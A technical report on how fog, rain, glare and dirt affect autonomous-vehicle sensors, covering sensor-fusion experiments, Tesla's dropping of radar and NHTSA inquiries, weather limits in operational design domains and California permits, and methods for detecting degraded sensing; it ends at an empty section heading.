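An extra sensor can also make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to L4DR and 3D-LRF, two existing networks that combine lidar with imaging radar. They tested them on K-Radar, the South Korean dataset described earlier, and sorted the recordings by how much of the camera's view the weather had hidden. The table gives average precision for cars, where a detected box must overlap the true one by at least 50% as seen from above.

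| Network and sensors | Clear camera view | Partly hidden | Fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera simply added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera simply added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera weighted by reliability | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

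When the camera's view was fully hidden, adding its data without weighting lowered 3D-LRF's score by a third. Weighting the data by reliability prevented nearly all of that loss. Park and colleagues labelled training images as clean, partly hidden or fully hidden, and trained the software to compare the camera's features with the lidar and radar features for the same spot. A small network then learned to estimate the reliability of each image region from the image alone. In the car, the system reduces the least reliable regions to 20% of their normal strength before it combines the data.

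When Park and colleagues trained L4DR without the labels, so that it learned the weights only from its detection errors, its overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. With the full method it scored 82.0, the best result in their comparison, compared with 77.5 without a camera. In heavy snow, the camera raised the score from 53.8 to 60.4.

Lidar also remained useful in bad weather. Two systems that used only a camera and radar scored 41.5 and 46.7 overall, and adding lidar raised their scores to 66.4 and 64.9. The comparison puts radar at some disadvantage, because these systems were designed for older radars and the researchers discarded the height measurements to make the data fit.

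### Why failures must be independent

If a camera and a radar each miss 5% of objects, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of objects, or 25 in 10,000. If the radar instead misses 40% of the objects that the camera misses, both will miss 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, or 200 in 10,000. That is eight times as many, even though each sensor still misses 5% overall.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a general approximation for two systems that each fail with a small probability p:

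P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is zero when they are independent and about 0.37 in the example. The formula also shows that better sensors help less when failures are correlated. Halving both miss rates to 2.5% would cut joint misses to a quarter if the failures were independent, but at this correlation it only halves them, to about 1%.

Weather alone can produce such a correlation. If two sensors each miss 2% of objects in good weather and 62% in bad weather, and the weather is bad 5% of the time, each misses 5% of objects on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same object about 2% of the time, almost always in bad weather. If one of them instead missed 5% in every kind of weather, both would miss the same object 0.25% of the time.

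Radar is a better backup for a camera in fog than lidar is, because fog impairs both lidar and cameras. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends that engineers judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

Software can also cause shared failures. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.66, while using different network designs had little effect. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation further but did not make the errors independent. These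 are simplified problems, and the researchers warn against applying the figures directly to real cameras, lidar and radar.

Independence would also make safety much easier to prove. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, on their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of whether perception is safer than a human driver needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two fully independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the direct test.

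A car can have two complete driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, instead of one that needs every sensor. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) contrasts this design with a single combined system, which may fail when mud covers the camera. With two systems, the car could continue on radar and lidar, and it would lose both only if they failed at once. This only works if each system can drive well enough by itself, which is hard for radar and lidar because neither can read a traffic light.

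Combining the two sensors' results involves a further trade-off. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses few obstacles but also brakes for every false report from either one. If it brakes only when both agree, it rarely brakes for a false report but misses more obstacles. For example, when each sensor independently misses 5% of obstacles, the car misses 9.75% of them.

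### How Tesla gave up radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that new cars would no longer have radar, and soon began disabling it in cars already on the road. Some of its engineers were appalled, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. They feared more accidents when raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras, and asked a trusted former executive how to change Musk's mind, but Musk overruled them. The account relies on anonymous former employees, so it is good evidence of a dispute but weaker evidence of how many engineers objected.

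Cost seems to have been one motive. Just Auto reports that the same investigation found that radar was expensive and that Musk was determined to cut costs during the supply shortages of 2021. Musk has given a technical reason, writing in messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Imaging radars with much finer resolution are now available, which weakens that part of his argument.

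Tesla returned to radar hardware, at least for a time. CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars* reports that a December 2022 filing with the US communications regulator pointed to a new radar from January 2023. InsideEVs reported later in 2023 that cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer had a high-resolution radar. FSD still relies on cameras alone.

During its first investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA reviewed the switch to cameras. It said in March 2026 that its findings included limitations of the camera-only system, but did not list them publicly. Tesla had also given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA said the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

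The agency demanded the emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. The document's contents are not public, and its title does not show when Tesla wrote it, what kind of radar it concerns or what it concludes.

The letter also asked for any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 switch, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. This request may prove more informative, because a test of the same car in the same fog with and without radar would settle much of the dispute.

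### The case for cameras alone

Musk's technical argument is that a sensor adds work and little safety if the software often has to ignore it when its readings conflict with another sensor's. For example, an older radar may register a bridge as a stopped truck while the camera identifies it correctly.

The experiment by Park and colleagues supports the general claim that an added sensor can reduce accuracy, but the sensor that did so was a weather-covered camera added to lidar and radar. Weighting the camera by its reliability removed most of the harm. Disagreement between sensors is also useful evidence that one of them has a problem. A car with only cameras doesn't have to resolve disagreements between camera and radar, but it lacks a second kind of measurement to check the cameras against.

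Supporters of cameras also point out that humans drive by sight. Road builders design signs, lane markings and traffic lights for eyes, so a good enough camera system should be able to drive wherever a person can. This is a strong argument in clear weather, but in fog and glare it mostly shows that a camera system could match human drivers, who also crash in those conditions. It is also no reason to reject a sensor that can detect a truck in fog when a person can't.

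A more practical argument for using cameras alone is that they are easier to deploy at scale. A company with millions of similar cars can collect recordings of rare events from all of them and train one network on one kind of data. Recordings from each additional sensor have to match the others in time and position, and a new lidar or radar model may produce different data, so engineers would have to record and train again. Cheap sensors can also go into more cars. If a camera system prevents half as many crashes per car as a more expensive system but is installed in ten times as many cars, it prevents five times as many crashes in total.

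More training data helps a camera system in fog only while the images still contain usable contrast. A company can also use lidar on a few test cars to check the distances its cameras estimate, without fitting lidar to every car it sells.

### The false-braking inquiry

Owners filed 107 complaints about false braking in three months after radar was removed, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months, Carscoops reports. That is an increase from about 1.5 a month to about 36. If radar had caused most false braking, removing it should have reduced complaints. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told the Washington Post that the loss of radar was a major cause of the problem but not the only one.

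NHTSA opened an inquiry, PE22002, into unexpected braking in Teslas in February 2022. It first covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 (NHTSA, 2022), and eventually 695,000. The agency closed it on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. In the closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, NHTSA (2026) counts 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or about one for every 27 cars. Most came from Tesla's records, and 1,182 were complaints to the agency.

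Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Losing 15 mph in two seconds requires braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, roughly half as hard as the emergency stop assumed earlier. Many incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and didn't stop. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low.

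NHTSA found only that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" away from radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. This suggests that the early camera-only software braked falsely more often, but it doesn't establish the cause. Complaints to the agency began to rise in November 2021, about six months after Tesla announced the change, and the rise coincided with a recall and press coverage that may have prompted more owners to complain.

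In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates to reduce false braking. Incident reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Camera-only software can apparently brake falsely much less often than the first version did. However, these counts are not adjusted for distance driven, and some owners may have stopped reporting a familiar problem.

The decline also does not show whether the software became better at recognising empty roads or just less likely to brake. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for data that would help answer this for FSD. Closing PE22002 did not mean the agency had found the cars free of defects, and it can investigate again.

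### What additional sensors cost

*DinoRADE* (2026) describes lidar hardware as expensive and the combination of radar and camera as cheap, so radar is easier to add to an ordinary car. A robotaxi company can recover the cost of lidar through fares, but a carmaker has to add it to the price of the car, even for buyers who will rarely use the system.

Extra sensors also need computing power. In Park and colleagues' tests, adding the camera and its weighting doubled L4DR's calculations per frame and slowed it from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second. At the slower rate, a car going 105 km/h travels 7 metres between results. A commercial system would need faster software or a more powerful computer.

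Calibration is a continuing problem because the software has to know where each sensor points. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, about the width of a car. Timing differences also cause errors, since a car at 105 km/h moves 1.5 metres between two sensor readings taken 50 milliseconds apart. The software may then detect two objects where there is one, or match a radar echo to the wrong car. Park and colleagues gained up to 1.8 points just by letting the software search a small area around the expected position for the best match.

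*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists vibration and temperature among the causes of such errors. It also lists faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar, including mud or insects on the protective cover, water inside the housing and lost data packets. Driving behind a truck on a salted winter road could dirty every forward sensor within minutes. The paper also notes that fusion can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a car may lose its backup while its list of objects still looks normal.

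More sensors don't guarantee that a car can keep driving, either. Waymo's robotaxis had lidar and radar when they stopped in San Francisco fog.

### What carmakers have chosen

In the United States, Waymo uses three types of sensor, while Tesla uses cameras. This difference partly reflects the level of automation, because Tesla can count on a human to watch the road as well.

Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for German motorways, in 2022 with cameras, radar and lidar. In China, BYD announced three versions of its driver-assistance system in February 2025. The two more expensive versions include lidar, and the basic one uses cameras and radar. XPeng left lidar out of its P7+ saloon in late 2024 but kept radar. A car without lidar may therefore still have radar, the sensor that fog affects least.

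## Writing weather limits into the operational design domain

Once engineers have chosen the sensors, they have to decide what weather the car may drive in and write those limits into its operational design domain (ODD). A Level 4 car has to stay within its ODD without a driver's help.

A weather limit has to be measurable, because software cannot check an entry such as "no heavy fog". To write one, engineers list the weather conditions on the planned routes and choose a quantity to measure for each. They then work out a threshold from the detection range, decide how the car will measure the quantity on the road, and define what the car does when the weather crosses the threshold.

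### Classes of rain, snow and fog

Engineers can take the list of conditions from a published standard. *PAS 1883:2020*, a specification from the British national standards body, BSI, divides the conditions that affect visibility as follows.

| Condition | Quantity | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rate in mm/h | Light: below 2.5. Moderate: 2.5 to 7.6. Heavy: 7.6 to 50. Violent: 50 to 100. Cloudburst: above 100 |
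| Snow | Visibility, as judged by a person | Light: above 1 km. Moderate: 0.5 to 1 km. Heavy: below 0.5 km |
| Airborne particles | Meteorological optical range (MOR) in metres | By type only: marine particles, mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash |
| Daylight | Height of the sun in degrees, and its position | Sun in front, behind, left or right |

The rain classes are optional, but developers must give the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and state the time and area over which they average it. For example, if rain falls at 42 mm/h for one minute and at 2 mm/h for the other nine, the ten-minute average is 6 mm/h. That counts as moderate rain, even though the car spent a minute in heavy rain.

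This work contributed to ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023. BSI withdrew its own specification in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the international standard. The contents list of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) has separate entries for rainfall, snowfall, particulates and illumination. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of the ISO scheme, including a rain class with the same limits as BSI's moderate rain.

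BSI's class names are too coarse to serve as limits. In the outdoor tests in Darmstadt, lidars began to lose points on their targets at about 10 mm/h of rain, and one lost every target at about 50 mm/h. BSI would call both "heavy rain". Numerical limits work better. BSI prints a real example from Capri, a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, whose vehicles could operate in rain of up to 10 mm/h, wind of up to 15 metres a second, and light or moderate snow. The printed example contains no fog limit, so a reader can't tell whether the vehicles were supposed to stop in fog or whether fog was not expected.

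### From detection range to a speed limit

The stopping distance worked out earlier, v·t + v²/(2a), has to fit inside the detection range R. For a reaction time t and a braking rate a, the highest speed v that allows this is

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, gives reasonable values for t and a. For approval at 80 km/h, a manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 60 metres. The minimum rises to 90 metres at 100 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. These figures are based on braking at 5 metres per second squared (a). Subtracting the braking distance leaves 10 to 20 metres, which the car covers in about half a second (t).

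The table uses t = 0.5 seconds and the lidar ranges calculated earlier for a dark car in fog. It assumes that tyres on the wet road allow braking at only 3.5 metres per second squared.

| MOR | Lidar range, dark car | Top speed, dry road | Top speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 70 m | 87 km/h | 74 km/h |
| 100 m | 48 m | 70 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 50 m | 31 m | 55 km/h | 47 km/h |

For the middle row on a wet road, a·t is 1.75 and 2aR is 336, so v = √(3.06 + 336) − 1.75 = 16.7 metres a second, or 60 km/h. The wet column often applies because fog tends to leave the road damp.

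Reaction time affects the speed limit about as much as grip does. If the software needs several detections before it treats an object as real, and so brakes after 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, the dry-road limit in the first row falls from 87 to 72 km/h.

Engineers can also start with a speed and calculate the fog threshold for it. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road needs a range of 91 metres, and the lidar in this example reaches that far only if the MOR is at least 350 metres. At 50 km/h the car needs a range of 26 metres, which requires an MOR of about 40 metres.

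The second figure is too optimistic for a city. It holds only if the system detects every dark object at the edge of its theoretical range, and even the best experimental systems miss many pedestrians in fog well inside that range. A safer threshold is based on how far away the whole system can reliably detect the most difficult object that matters on that road. The weakest sensor the car depends on then sets the limit. Radar may reach 200 metres in the same fog, but if the car needs lidar to distinguish a stopped vehicle from a road sign, the extra range doesn't justify a higher speed.

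German traffic law applies the same reasoning to human drivers. When fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres, nobody may drive faster than 50 km/h.

Glare has no comparable formula, since the loss depends on the lens, the windscreen and the dirt on both. Engineers have to measure how far the car detects objects at different sun angles and set the threshold from the results. Cloud cover is uncertain, but software can calculate the sun's position for any place and minute, so a robotaxi could rule out a westbound road at sunset before it accepts a trip.

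### Measuring the weather and leaving the ODD

A weather threshold is useful only if the car can tell when it has crossed it. The wiper sensor responds to water on the glass and doesn't measure rainfall in millimetres per hour. A roadside weather station measures meteorological optical range (MOR), but only at its own location. A developer therefore has to specify the instrument along with the number, or choose a quantity the car can measure itself, such as the distance at which it currently detects lane markings and other vehicles.

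The draft of ISO 34503 (ISO, 2022) calls for the driving system to determine current conditions in near real time, compare them with the ODD, and forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act. The draft excludes requirements for measuring each condition, so two companies could adopt the same fog limit but measure fog quite differently.

The forecast matters because a car can enter a fog bank too fast to stop within its lidar range. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in clear air and enters fog with an MOR of 50 metres, where its lidar range allows only 55 km/h. If it reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared, it covers about 68 metres before it reaches the lower speed. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers about 150 metres. Until it has slowed to 55 km/h, it is going too fast to stop for something 31 metres ahead. The ODD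 can prevent this only if the car detects the fog bank from outside, is warned by another vehicle, or drives more slowly wherever fog is likely.

The ISO draft lists three responses when a car is about to leave its ODD: moving to a minimal risk condition, asking a user to take over, or continuing in a mode with reduced performance. Each weather threshold in the ODD should specify one of these responses and a rule for re-entry. If a car leaves its ODD when the meteorological optical range falls below 200 metres and re-enters once it rises above 200, patchy fog could move the car in and out of its ODD every few seconds. Requiring 300 metres for re-entry would prevent most of this switching.

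The draft also allows limits on duration, such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall". A car at 100 km/h covers 3.3 kilometres in that time, so such an allowance makes sense only if the sensors still reach far enough in the rain, or if the car slows down until they do.

### What California's permits allow

The weather limits in California's permits fall short of this method. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to test and deploy automated cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately licenses passenger service. The table gives the weather terms announced for Waymo and for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed.

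| Date | Permit | Weather terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Waymo, driverless testing (DMV) | Fog and light rain |
| September 2021 | Waymo, deployment (DMV) | Rain and light fog |
| September 2021 | Cruise, deployment (DMV) | Light rain and light fog |
| February 2022 | Both, passenger service with a safety driver (CPUC) | No heavy fog or heavy rain |
| June 2022 | Cruise, driverless passenger service (CPUC) | No heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow |

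None of these announcements gives a numerical weather limit. Automotive Fleet's 2018 report on the first permit listed fog and "light" rain for Waymo, while the announcement by the California DMV (2021) listed rain and "light" fog. Waymo may have become more confident in rain and less confident in fog, or only the wording may have changed.

The terms also leave gaps. In September 2021 the DMV allowed Cruise to drive in light rain, while in February 2022 the CPUC ruled out heavy rain. If both agencies had used BSI's classes, rain of 5 mm/h would have exceeded the DMV's limit but not the CPUC's. The DMV's limit presumably applied, because a company needs a DMV permit before it can get one from the CPUC. According to the CPUC's later *Resolution TL-19137*, Cruise's cars would not operate in "heavy rain or fog", which could mean heavy fog or any fog.

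The DMV's announcement lists weather in which the cars may drive, while the CPUC announcement of June 2022 lists weather in which they may not. Neither mentions dust, so a car must stop for a dust cloud if the ODD contains only what is allowed, but may drive into it if the ODD contains everything that isn't forbidden. Under a rule in the ISO draft, a developer who names a broad category accepts everything within it. Waymo's unqualified "rain" would then include a cloudburst, which is clearly not what the CPUC intended.

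The same wording can also cover very different demands. Cruise's and Waymo's permits both allowed "light fog", but Cruise's cars had a maximum speed of 30 mph, while Waymo could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. With the reaction time and braking used above, stopping takes 25 metres from 30 mph and 99 metres from 65 mph. For the lidar in the earlier example, these distances correspond to a minimum MOR of about 35 metres and about 420 metres.

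Limits on hours and speed can also restrict the weather conditions a car faces, even if they don't mention weather. Cruise's 2021 permit covered only the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., when a low sun is almost never a problem in San Francisco. In December 2022, Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to operate around the clock and at up to 35 mph, which it called a measured expansion after more than 600,000 driverless miles (Cruise, 2022). The longer hours would have brought sunrise and sunset glare into the ODD, and the extra 5 mph would have raised the stopping distance by almost a third, to 32 metres, yet neither change required new wording about weather. The CPUC does require an updated passenger safety plan when a change in hours, speed or weather materially affects the existing one, which gives its staff a chance to notice such side effects.

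The companies propose these limits themselves. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, describes driverless permits as covering a designated area under conditions "identified by the operator". This is reasonable because the operator knows its sensors best, but the operator also has a commercial interest in wide limits and vague wording.

California approved new regulations for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Companies must now submit a safety case, which is an organised argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Makers of cars and other light vehicles must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. The text adopted by the California DMV requires companies applying for deployment to have tested "throughout the intended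 operational design domain". A company that wants to include fog in that domain therefore has to test in fog, though perhaps not much. If 1% of its test miles are in fog, that is only 500 miles out of 50,000.

The new rules allow heavy trucks for the first time and require them to drive 500,000 miles in each phase. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that up to 400,000 of the total may come from other states if the ODD there was comparable. Miles from a dry desert highway may or may not count toward a permit that covers winter fog in the Central Valley, depending on how strictly the DMV interprets "comparable."

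### Limits based on sensing range

UN Regulation No. 157, which applies to Level 3 cars, originally limited them to 60 km/h. The version that raised the limit to 130 km/h has been in force since January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

The regulation addresses poor visibility mainly through what the sensors can still detect. The manufacturer declares the forward detection range, and an independent technical service checks it in tests. The car must then adapt its top speed to its actual detection range and braking performance, so that it can always stop behind a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for conditions that shorten the range, such as preventing activation, slowing the car or handing control back to the driver. When the environment no longer permits operation, the system must normally ask the driver to take over at once.

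This rule covers dust, glare and a dirty sensor as well as fog, without anyone having to foresee and classify each one. It also adjusts automatically when a manufacturer fits better sensors. But it depends entirely on the car measuring its own range correctly. If the car wrongly measures its range as 150 metres, it will still drive at 130 km/h. A weather limit in millimetres or metres is cruder, but an outsider can check it with a separate instrument. The two work best together, with the measured range setting the speed and a fixed weather limit as a backstop in case the measurement is wrong.

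This approach gives the buyer of a Level 3 car less certainty. Someone who plans to work during a motorway journey can't tell from a forecast of "moderate rain" whether the system will be available, because that depends on the spray, the light and the state of the windscreen.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the rules take effect in January 2027. One of the two texts is a UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), for countries that approve vehicles under the UN system. The other is a global technical regulation that the United States helped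 draft, though NHTSA would have to turn it into a federal rule before it could bind carmakers there. A separate guidance document explains how to apply the requirements, including those on ODDs, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that its drafters planned to present a refined version in September 2026. The examples in this guidance may matter more for weather limits than the rules themselves if they lead approval authorities to expect measured thresholds.

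China, which also helped write the global regulation, is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4. They will add more detailed technical requirements and strengthen user training and information to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), an article on the state portal China.org.cn, reported in June that the standard had been drafted and was going through approval. The standard will also introduce standardised test scenarios. If these include fog of a stated density, every manufacturer selling in China will have to produce comparable results.

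### When the driver has to choose the weather

No one is required to set a weather limit that a Level 2 car enforces. Laws in many countries rely on the driver to choose suitable conditions. Under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, drivers remain responsible at all times and must constantly monitor both their surroundings and the system's performance. The system assists them within its "system boundaries", so a driver in fog needs to know where those boundaries are.

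In 2024, NHTSA doubted that drivers using Tesla's FSD knew it was up to them to decide whether to use it in poor visibility. In its defence, Tesla cites warnings in the owner's manual and on the car's display, but these are about paying attention. If a manual lists fog and low sun as limitations without giving a distance or a speed, the driver still has to judge whether the fog ahead is too thick for the cameras.

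Tesla's advertising has suggested the opposite. In a May 2024 email, NHTSA noted that the company's online store described a car able to "drive itself almost anywhere", though a disclaimer on the same page said drivers must supervise it. A chat assistant on the website described trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat, without any such disclaimer. The agency also observed that social media reach the public sooner than owner's manuals do, and asked Tesla to make its messages consistent.

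Besides the claims about whiteouts and "all conditions" described earlier, NHTSA's July 2026 letter quotes a later Tesla post saying that FSD works anywhere it is available, "not just on one highway at noon in July in perfect conditions". Another said that FSD isn't limited to "specific conditions". A third said that for $99 a month a car "becomes your own @Robotaxi under your supervision". The company running a real robotaxi decides which weather it drives in, so the comparison could easily lead a buyer to think that Tesla had made that decision for FSD.

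NHTSA asks whether each statement implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to correct it. Some of the posts can be defended as literally true. FSD may well have driven through a whiteout in the video that Tesla was answering, which would make "can drive" accurate. But a driver deciding whether to switch FSD on also needs to know whether the car could stop for a vehicle hidden in the snow, and one successful drive doesn't establish that.

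NHTSA has also asked Tesla to describe every way it tells customers, before and after purchase, about FSD's limits in reduced visibility, and to provide its own assessment of whether customers understand those limits. The most useful answer would come from showing owners pictures of fog or glare, asking whether they would use FSD, and comparing their responses with the measured detection range in the same conditions.

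Tesla could close much of the gap by enforcing a limit in software. The car could block FSD from starting, or lower its top speed, when its detection range is too short, as a Level 3 car must. The driver would remain responsible but would no longer have to guess what the cameras can detect.

### Combined conditions

Separate limits for each kind of weather can allow an unsafe combination. In fog with an MOR of 200 metres on a dry road, the lidar from the earlier example allows 87 km/h. Rain without fog might weaken light as much as fog with an MOR of 1,000 metres, halve the reflectivity of a dark car, and reduce braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. The lidar would then detect the car at 104 metres, which allows 91 km/h. If this fog and rain occur together, the range falls to 54 metres and the safe speed to 64 km/h, so an automated car with a limit of 85 km/h for fog and for rain could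 drive 21 km/h too fast.

BSI advises developers to consider combinations of conditions, and notes that a checklist with one line per condition may not be able to express them. Written rules can express these combinations. For example, one of BSI's rules allows driving on motorways except in rain, and the ISO draft describes a car that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) sets joint boundaries for fog and vehicle lighting, so how much fog is acceptable depends on the lighting.

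Five levels each of fog, rain, sun angle and road grip give 625 combinations, most of which no test fleet will ever encounter often enough to measure. A speed limit tied to the current detection range and grip avoids the need to set separate limits for most of them, which is another reason to prefer it as the main rule.

### Limits written after the fact

Vague limits also let a company argue after a crash that its car was outside the ODD. If a permit allows light fog without defining it, the company can claim that the fog in which its car failed was heavy. The crash then counts as an unusual event outside the ODD rather than as a failure within it. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility would have the same effect if a company used it as an ODD limit. It covers conditions that keep the system from properly classifying objects, so every such failure in fog would fall outside the limit.

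An honest company might also want to tighten a limit after a crash, and it should be free to do so, but investigators should judge the crash by the limit that applied at the time. This requires the company to file the threshold, the instrument and the averaging time before the car goes into service, and the car to store the measured value during each drive.

Current recording rules don't guarantee a record of the weather conditions when a car asks its driver to take over. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to store the time of the request and a reason for it. The listed reasons include a planned event, an unplanned event and a system failure, but there is no separate code for weather, and the minimum data set doesn't include visibility or detection range. An investigator could learn from these data that the car requested a takeover at 17:04:10, but would have to find out elsewhere how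 thick the fog was.

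## Detecting during the drive that the sensors no longer see enough

A speed limit based on detection range works only if the car can estimate that range while driving. This is hard because missed objects don't appear in the software's output. If the software reports no cars on a foggy road, there may be none, or it may be unable to detect them. The car therefore has to rely on indirect signs of degraded sensing, such as dirt on the lens, weak contrast, or missing lidar echoes from the distant road surface.

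### Blocked lenses

Dirt on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past it, so a simple blockage detector looks for patches that hardly change during, say, 30 seconds of driving. It doesn't work while the car is standing still, and it can mistake a uniform grey sky for a blockage. It also takes a long time to detect a sudden splash of mud, and may miss a thin film that lets the moving scene show through.

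Newer detectors use a neural network to label each part of the image as clear or soiled. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compared nine such networks on 5,000 public images from the car-parts supplier Valeo. The networks sorted pixels into four classes, from clear to opaque, and the best one labelled 94.0% of the pixels correctly. An older method that labels small square tiles had reached 87.4%, but it was tested on Valeo's much larger private collection, so the two results are not directly comparable.

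The public images also had problems. Valeo had recorded them in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames and split frames from the same run between the training and test sets, so a network could score well by memorising the scene. Beránek and colleagues corrected this by keeping each run together. They also found labels that were cut off in 685 images, unclear in another 519 and inconsistent in about 1,375, together about half the collection. The score of 94.0% therefore partly measures agreement with doubtful labels.

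Even with perfect labels, a score based on pixels is a poor measure of safety. In the camera example used earlier, a car 100 metres away is about 10 pixels wide, so an undetected drop of water could hide the car and barely change the score.

A detector also has to recognise several kinds of contamination. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset for testing perception, adds dirt, water blur, scratches and fog-like soiling to ordinary driving images. A network trained only on images with mud on the lens might not recognise a scratched one.

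### Contrast and saturation

Software can estimate the density of fog from the lane markings. The difference in brightness between a marking and the road falls as e^(−σx), where σ is the extinction coefficient and x the distance. If the difference is D₁ at distance x₁ and D₂ at the greater distance x₂, then

σ = ln(D₁/D₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

For example, if the difference is 60 grey levels at 10 metres and 24 at 40 metres, σ is ln(2.5)/30, or about 0.03 per metre. That corresponds to a meteorological optical range (MOR) of about 100 metres.

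The method needs visible markings of even quality, so it fails when snow covers them or the paint is worn. It is also unreliable at night, when headlamps light the nearer marking more strongly. It doesn't detect glare, because stray light in the lens adds the same brightness to the marking and the road. The difference in brightness between them therefore stays the same for both the near and far markings, and the formula still indicates clear air.

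Software can check for glare by counting saturated pixels, but the count can also be misleading. In the camera example, the sun's disc is about six pixels wide, so it saturates only about 30 pixels out of a million. The stray light around it may hide a car without saturating any more pixels. A bright sky or a snowy field can saturate thousands of pixels while the road stays visible.

Another approach measures fine detail in the image, which fades in fog. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), a study of visibility estimation for aviation, describes VisNet, a network that uses a Fourier transform to isolate rapid changes in brightness across the image. But an empty desert road has little fine detail even on a clear day.

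### Lidar echoes

Fog weakens lidar echoes and adds false points close to the car. A monitor can therefore detect fog by counting points just in front of the sensor and measuring the strength of echoes from the road at a known distance. At a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 100 metres, the echo from the road 20 metres ahead is about 30% as strong as in clear air.

Wet asphalt weakens the lidar echo, as fog does, so echo strength alone cannot distinguish fog from a damp road. Counting nearby points to detect fog doesn't work with every lidar either, since one of the three products tested outdoors in Darmstadt reported almost no false points in fog.

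The monitor can also track how many distant points the lidar records. This number falls in fog, but also when the car leaves a street lined with buildings for open country. A map, or a recording of the same road in clear weather, would help distinguish the two causes.

### Comparing sensors and maps

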